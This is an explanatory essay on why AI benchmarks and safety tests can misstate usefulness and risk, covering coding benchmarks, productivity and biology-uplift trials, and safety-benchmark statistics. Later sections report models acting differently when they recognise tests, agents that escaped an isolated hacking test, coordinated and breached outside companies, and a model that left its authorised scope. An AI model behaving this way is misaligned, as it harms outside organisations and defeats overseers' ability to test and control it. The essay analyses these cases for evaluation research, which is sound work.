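At least 27 percent of the benchmarks took some of their questions from data that were already available. This can distort scores in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American maths exam, bans calculators, so its examiners choose numbers people can handle on paper. A benchmark built from its questions can't measure how well a system copes with larger numbers.

The review shows that designers often fail to check whether their benchmarks are valid, but the unchecked benchmarks may still be valid. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, and everything since 2024. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

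### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to look for a gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness, because a program and a person can both judge the same code. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change to the code (a patch), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the software. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from such projects, uses a program instead of maintainers to judge patches. The program runs tests on each patch and counts it as correct if it passes them all.

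METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison of automated tests and human review. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 tasks from two large projects, and its patches passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing patches had too few tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing patch, about a third of the average time maintainers had taken to do these tasks from scratch.

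Four passing patches are too few to estimate a rate, and METR's staff did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) addressed both problems in a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

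The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Some rejections are therefore a matter of taste or chance, and METR adjusted for this. If the maintainers accept 34 of 100 AI patches, METR divides by 0.68 and reports 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' overall success rate was 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged it than when the program did.

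The adjustment may be slightly unfair to the models, because a maintainer could recognise an old human patch and accept it for that reason. More importantly, each model had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. Some patches failed only on code quality, which a model might have fixed if a maintainer had pointed it out. The study is good evidence that test scores overstate how often a first attempt is ready to use, but METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test score, but this depended on which models it included.

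### Tests that reject good code

Automatic tests can also make a system look worse than it is. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

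OpenAI explains elsewhere that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for anyone who solves the problem differently. For example, a programmer might add a function called "total" and write a test that calls it by name. A patch that does the same job with a function called "sum" would fail, even if the problem description never mentioned a name.

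The 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to check problems that models tended to fail, which are the most likely to have bad tests.

METR's maintainers seem to have found the opposite. They looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. A simple formula helps to reconcile the two results:

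share of usable patches = P × a + (1 − P) × b,

where P is the share that pass the tests, a is the share of passing patches that people could use, and b is the share of failing patches that they could use. METR's study suggests that a is about one half, after its adjustment, and that b is small. But b depends on how good the system is.

Suppose the tests for 82 of the 500 problems reject every correct solution, and the tests for the other 418 are perfect. A system that correctly solves half the problems in each group would fail the tests on 291 problems, and 41 of those failures (14 percent) would be correct solutions. A system that correctly solves 95 percent of each group would score only 79 percent. It would fail the tests on about 103 problems, and about 78 of those failures (76 percent) would be correct solutions. METR tested older models, and most of their failures were probably wrong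 solutions, while OpenAI audited the problems that models still failed.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. There is no good reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Whether AI saves programmers time

A company that buys an AI tool wants patches that a maintainer would merge, but it also wants the work done sooner. The best-known test of whether AI speeds up work is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, in which 16 programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most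 used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent. Asking people whether a tool helps is much easier than timing them, but here the programmers reported a speedup when AI had slowed them down.

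The sample was small and unusual. These programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they had less to gain from a tool that could explain the code, and only 44 percent had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues said the result did not rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models helping in this one.

In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with newer tools and 57 programmers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time by 18 percent for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4 percent for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The first runs from a 38 percent reduction in time to a 9 percent increase, and the second from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase.

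METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time on five of them and save 5 percent on the others, for a total saving of 27.5 percent. If she keeps four of the first five out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 12.5 percent. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made people more selective.

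This resembles the search under the lamp, since METR could time only the tasks that people were willing to do without AI, and those were the tasks where AI helped least. METR disclosed this and did not present its figures as the full effect. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to account for the missing tasks and people and estimated a 20 percent speedup, but it deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large effect and did not offer the figure as a best guess.

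### More code, but few more releases

If programmers do work faster, they should finish more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for such an increase in the records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, to agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all of these tools.

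| What the researchers counted | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI's benefit would appear as a 180 percent rise if measured in commits, but a 30 percent rise if measured in releases. Lines of code are the easiest to count and the least informative, because AI can write more code than a task needs.

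Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, so extra code piles up in front of them. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the AI-assisted work at one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output at a stage is

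Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code and H is the amount of human review, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and beyond that more code makes almost no difference unless people also do more reviewing.

The researchers also tracked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps became more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The data can't show whether the new apps are poor or people need more time to find them.

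This study is far larger than METR's trials and covers tools from 2022 to 2026, but nobody assigned the tools at random. A programmer may start paying for an AI agent just as she begins an ambitious project, and she would have written some of the extra code anyway. The researchers matched people on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same analysis on tools without AI, which helps but can't rule this out. Release counts are also an imperfect measure, because one release may contain much more than another. The records leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

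Estimates of how much AI increases coding output vary widely. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study of 160,000 programmers in which AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly code output by 3.6 percent. That seems to be an average effect, whereas the 180 percent figure is for people who adopted every kind of tool, so the two estimates do not directly conflict.

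### Research without a fixed score

AI agents have beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without such a measure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers.

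The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults in their computing environment and produced complete papers. The original authors then graded the papers as conference reviewers would and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The authors thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them too soon. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the work and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

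Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same faults, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the result may already be out of date.

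A comparison with human work would have helped more. METR's maintainers reviewed human patches alongside the AI ones, which showed how harsh they were in general. Nobody asked a good researcher to spend six days on the same two questions, so we don't know how a person would have scored. The reviewers' objections to the choice of data and the reasoning are still strong evidence that these two papers were bad, even if a person would have needed more than six days to write a good one.

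### What it costs to measure usefulness

Several researchers want to measure usefulness directly instead of inferring it from benchmarks. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose that evaluators measure how a system changes what its users can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before.

Suppose a student scores 60 on an essay without AI and 80 with its help, but two months later scores 55 when she writes alone. Compared with her first score, the system has added 20 points to her assisted work and taken 5 from her unassisted work. A school and an employer could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the system. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore want evaluators to report several indicators for each group of users, over time. Their case for a general gap between benchmark scores and real use is weaker than their proposal. They report 28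 examples in one place and 25 in another, and some examples involve older prediction systems, such as a hospital alarm for sepsis, which are weak evidence about current language models.

Each direct method has its own costs.

| Method | Cost in money and time | Why results are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers review patches | Hours of specialist work for each new model | Reviewers differ, and they rejected 32% of merged human patches |
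| Randomised trial of programmers | In METR's first trial, about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 in pay | People choose their own tasks, and newer models appear before the results do |
| Authors grade an agent's research | $3,000 of model use per run, plus computing and days of expert time | Every question is different, and each needs an unpublished paper |
| Records of programmers' activity | Little per person, but researchers need access to company data | People who adopt AI may differ from those who don't |
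| Following users over time | Months or years | Different users have different goals, so they need different measures |

Changing the design can fix one problem and worsen another. METR is considering trials that give everyone the same tasks. The results would be easier to compare, but the tasks would be less like real work. METR could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks. But even more people might then refuse to take part, and METR would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

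Evaluators could keep using the tests and have experts check them from time to time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes expert judgement as too slow and expensive for continuous use, and notes that in practice people mainly use it to calibrate other measures. In the earlier formula, experts would estimate a and b from a sample of patches, and the tests would supply P. If a system passes 70 percent of the tests and experts accept 50 of 100 passing patches, about 35 percent of all its patches both pass and are usable, give or take 7 points. The experts would have to repeat the check for each major new model, because training a system on similar tests could raise P and lower a. Medical researchers similarly need several trials before they can trust a surrogate endpoint.

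Using an AI system as the judge would be cheaper, but someone has to check the judge too. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, in agreement with the experts. Both papers were bad, so this result doesn't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

### Gaps that have closed

Some well-known complaints about AI at work no longer hold. Before the research experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what would go wrong, and 9 of the 11 who answered expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent using Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and released it without human help. The researchers also report that agents can now reproduce published research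 far better than they could two years ago.

The finding that AI slows programmers down is also out of date. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, although its follow-up can't show how much. AI-written code has also improved in quality, which was the main advance from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in METR's study of SWE-bench Verified. But the change from no mergeable patches in the 2025 study to about half of the passing ones in the 2026 study doesn't measure progress, because the 2025 tasks were much harder. Human patches for those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the 2026 tasks.

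There is less evidence of progress in research judgement. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent found and used a real dataset whose character had changed over time, whereas the earlier runs had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it then spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, most of it before it started testing its chosen method on a larger scale.

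## What AI safety tests can and cannot show

AI safety evaluators want to learn about harms that they hope will never happen. METR could ask maintainers whether they would merge an AI-written patch, but nobody can give an AI system to a terrorist to see what happens. Evaluators therefore rely on quick, harmless tests, and people often treat the results as evidence about situations that the tests did not include.

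### Easy tests and hard ones

The simplest safety test is a list of harmful requests. An evaluator sends each one to the model, a program or another AI model decides whether the reply is a refusal, and the score is the share of requests that the model refused. *BioTIER* (2026) presents a refusal benchmark for biology. Multiple-choice questions about hazards are just as easy to score, because they come with an answer key. The table lists four things that are much harder to find out.

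| What evaluators want to know | Why it is hard to test | What they can easily measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI would help a real attacker succeed | They can't let anyone build a weapon | Refusals and knowledge of hazards |
| How often a rare failure happens | It may take millions of tests to see one | Pass rates on a few thousand prompts |
| Whether long use harms people | The harm may take months to appear | Single replies or short conversations |
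| What many agents do together | Each agent's behaviour depends on the others | One agent at a time |

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the safety tests available in October 2023 and divided them into three layers. For misinformation, a first-layer test checks whether a system makes false statements, a second-layer test checks whether people believe them, and a third-layer test checks whether public trust in the news suffers. Most tests were at the first layer, and three-quarters covered only text. The team found four tests of audio and none of video. Even well-studied risks had gaps. Of 83 tests for stereotyping and similar harms, 17 percent were about gender and occupation, while religion, nationality and social class received little attention. The team did not claim to have found every test, and its findings are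 now dated.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found a similar imbalance. Of these, 170 (81 percent) tested for known risks, using prompts or triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of known risks, and only two could reveal a danger that nobody had foreseen. 79 percent of the benchmarks reduced safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished minor from severe harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the dividing line.

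Experts who probe a system by hand may find surprises without turning their work into a benchmark, so this review probably understates how much people look for unknown risks. But a company that reports only benchmark scores gives outsiders no evidence that it has looked for them. Only 34 percent of the benchmarks came with a statement of which risks they covered and which they left out.

Researchers have begun to test longer conversations. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, point out that a test of single replies can't detect a system that repeatedly encourages someone to depend on it. In their benchmark, an AI model plays a teenager or an adult and exchanges six turns with the system under test, and another model then judges the conversation. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models avoided the harmful behaviour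 in 53.1 percent of the relevant cases.

The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke particular failures, so the result doesn't show that AI harms people in nearly half of ordinary conversations. Six turns is also much shorter than months of daily use. Because the teenager is simulated, the benchmark can't measure whether using the system makes a teenager lonelier. It measures what the system says, as a proxy for what happens to the person. Human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed, so the scores also contain some judging error.

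### A virology exam and a laboratory

Biology is the best case for comparing an easy test with a hard one, because researchers have run both. In 2025 SecureBio, an American non-profit, released the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, a skill people usually learn in a laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions, and about three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22 percent. Recent AI models scored between 55 and 61 percent. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

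These scores helped persuade AI companies to add safeguards, which was a reasonable precaution, but the scores don't show that a beginner with a chatbot could make a virus. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and its questions use technical language that a beginner might not know how to use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Beam's developer also left out all the questions with images, which were 172 of the 279 in the version it used, although judging by eye is a large part of laboratory work.

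Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the hard test in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with instruction only in safety and in using AI. They had to work out for themselves which materials they needed and how to use them.

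The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The researchers had expected AI to raise the rate from about 19 to about 40 percent.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or making success more than two and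 a half times as likely. People with AI also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

A small gain per task can matter if it compounds. If someone needs to succeed at three tasks and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, it multiplies the chance of completing all three by 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7. But the model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial gives no evidence that the gains compounded.

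### Why the two results differ

People did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge. Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But Hindustan Times puts their score on the virology test at 28 percent, about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may be because the latest models are newer than the ones the beginners used. The rest is probably because beginners can't always ask the right question or recognise a wrong answer.

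*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of whether AI helps people with tasks related to biological and other weapons. The table lists five of them.

| Year | Participants | Setting | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30 experts | Controlled trial, mixed weapons topics | No significant gain |
| 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of a gain |
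| 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Results favoured AI, but with too few people to tell |
| 2026 | 57 beginners | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 2026 | 153 beginners | Laboratory | No significant gain |

The largest gain came from work on a computer, and none of the three laboratory studies found a clear gain. One possible explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because videos show how to handle the equipment.

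The other explanation is that the advice was bad. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave better advice. If wrong answers caused many of the failures, newer models could help beginners considerably more than the trial suggests, but better advice would help less if the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. The reanalysis can't fully separate the two explanations, because nobody knows how many participants would have succeeded with the right answer.

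*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also from SecureBio, warns against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the beginners without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the harder tasks.

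Neither the exam nor the trial shows how much danger current models pose. The exam tests what a model knows, with no person involved. The trial tested people, but with models that are now more than a year old, and apparently nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial of newer ones by October 2026. The trial lasted eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take longer. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether anyone could carry out the whole process. All the participants were beginners, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI.

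Hong and colleagues say their result may not be appropriate as a worst-case estimate. Citing it as proof that AI can't help make a biological weapon is an example of the streetlight effect, and so is citing the virology score as proof that AI can.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a company sends a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

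(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 tests, p is about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model 100 million times in similar situations, it could fail as many as 30,000 times.

| Tests without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |

The true number could also be zero. The calculation gives an upper limit, not a prediction, and even the limit depends on three assumptions.

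The first assumption is that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 requests are 100 requests, each worded 100 ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a request, the company has run only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises to 3 percent.

The second assumption is that the evaluator detects every failure. If the program that grades the replies has only a 50% chance of detecting each failure, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

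The third and most doubtful assumption is that the tests resemble real use. A person with bad intentions will keep trying after one request fails. If each new attempt had an independent 3 in 10,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For deliberate misuse, the company needs to know how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, which a failure rate per request doesn't measure.

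Yu and colleagues propose a correction for accidental mismatches between tests and use. They multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, and a collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content, which looks like a moderate difference. But requests for sexual content were also more than 100 times as common. By the formula, the model would answer about 1 request in 100,000 of the first kind and 9 in 1,000 of the second, a difference of roughly 800 times. (Yu and colleagues print 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their own figures.)

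Frequency alone is a poor guide to risk, because one answer that helps someone make a weapon could do more damage than a million rude jokes. Yu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to consider severity too, which is harder to estimate for the worst harms because they have rarely or never happened.

### Models that recognise a test

The rare-event calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is probably in a test. A test scenario may contain obvious clues, such as a company with an implausible name or a confidential document that appears at exactly the right moment.

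In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that they had trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The trained models took far fewer covert actions in experiments. But they often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

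Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of

(1 − 0.8) × 1% = 0.2%,

which is a fifth of the rate in real use. It also weakens a clean result. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only 2,000 would show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, so the upper limit would rise from 3 to 15 in 10,000.

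A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that takes an artificial scenario for fiction might play the villain, but never do anything similar for a real customer. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, for example by copying the files and tools of a real workplace. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but it may not write that down.

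### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

A model's safety score can rise even when nobody has worked on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this with 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

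| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right or wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
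| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with general capability. A developer could improve its results on those benchmarks just by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress on safety. The researchers call this "safetywashing".

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capabilities, because a model that gives fewer false answers is safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues conclude only that researchers who want to make a difference should work on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also produce one. The correlations with sycophancy and weapons knowledge are the most worrying,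 because the more capable models in this sample did worse.

These models are several generations old, but later studies support part of the finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled as tests of ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

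For example, one question in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, describes Maria and John often going to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and the accuracy score can't distinguish the two. In the study, this score tracked reasoning benchmarks better than other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

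Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method strongly influenced how models ranked. Benchmarks that used an AI judge ranked models similarly even when they were supposed to measure different things. The researchers acknowledge that tests which disagree aren't necessarily badly made, because "bias" may cover several separate faults. But the data don't support treating one bias score as a measure of bias in general.

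Tests of agents have the same difficulty. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks of agent safety. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The headline score, called F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

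F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

Here π is 0.527, so the score is 0.69. Five of the 21 models the researchers tested scored lower, even though all of them distinguished to some degree between safe and unsafe records.

Three of the four benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge, getting 4 percent of them right. An agent can score well on AgentHarm either by refusing a harmful task or by being unable to finish it, and the second kind of safety disappears as models improve. The sample is small, and the researchers did not expect tests of different behaviour to agree, but the result is still a good reason not to choose an agent by a single safety score.

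### Break-ins and a shelved release in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from one another. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

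These incidents are a reason not to trust a score on its own. OpenAI set out to measure how well its agents could hack, but the more important result was that they left the test and worked together, which a hacking score doesn't record. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Testing one agent at a time probably wouldn't have revealed an attack by hundreds.

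The incidents don't show how often such things happen. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many tests the companies ran without trouble. Because the OpenAI agents were being tested on hacking, their behaviour is weak evidence of how an assistant would act when asked to book a flight.

Later that year, internal testing appears to have worked as intended. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a company can find a serious problem before release and act on it, even when delay is costly.

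One well-documented failure proves that a model can leave its authorised scope, but thousands of clean tests can't rule it out; they only limit how often it happens under similar conditions. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI's tests would catch other problems, or whether the models it did release are free of this one. To judge how demanding the tests were, outsiders would need to know how often the model failed, under what conditions, and what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted.

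## The charge that AI alignment research avoids the hard problems

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of this research concerns future systems that are more capable than people and might resist correction or deceive whoever checks their work.

In December 2024 a member of the field accused most of his colleagues of working under the lamp. John Wentworth (2024) opens *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, with the policeman and the drunk, and then argues roughly as follows:

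1. Some problems decide whether advanced AI goes well, and humanity may not survive if nobody solves them.
2. Most alignment research addresses easier problems.
3. Funders, employers and AI companies favour people with visible results, which come sooner from easy problems.
4. Researchers who meet a hard problem tend to turn away from it, often without noticing.
5. Most of the work will therefore not help.

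Wentworth spends nearly all of the post on why researchers choose easy problems. He assumes that they do, says he isn't trying to convince anyone who disagrees, and links to earlier essays for the case against particular research programmes. He says that answering every programme's defence would take hundreds of pages. That is a fair reason to keep a post short, but it leaves his harshest claim unsupported in the post itself.

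### Which problems are the hard ones

His main example of a hard problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. Suppose an AI guards a diamond while the owners watch through a camera. If the AI puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the diamond will look safe whether or not it is still there. Training the AI on the owners' approval would reward it as much for showing the photograph as for protecting the diamond. Researchers usually improve a system by noticing its faults and fixing them, but they couldn't notice this fault from the camera image.

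Not everyone agrees that this is where the difficulty lies. One commenter pointed out that the lists of core problems Wentworth relies on all differ. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are both prominent alignment theorists, yet Christiano once published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. The commenter concluded that most people's views of the problem must be wrong, and guessed that researchers had lost as much by persisting with doomed theories as by choosing easy problems.

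This is a good reason to distrust any one list, but people who disagree about which problem is hardest can still agree that a given project addresses none of the candidates. Another commenter, who largely shares Wentworth's view, said that critics don't need to know where the answer is to rule out work that ignores a difficulty any solution must deal with. But critics still have to argue that any solution must deal with that difficulty, and much of the disagreement among theorists is about such arguments.

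Other readers objected that theory gives researchers no reliable sign that they are making progress. An experiment on a real model can show a researcher within a week that her idea is wrong, while a theorist can be wrong for years without finding out. One reader thought that theoretical work had been detached from reality, and that the field's biggest failure was waiting too long to experiment on real models.

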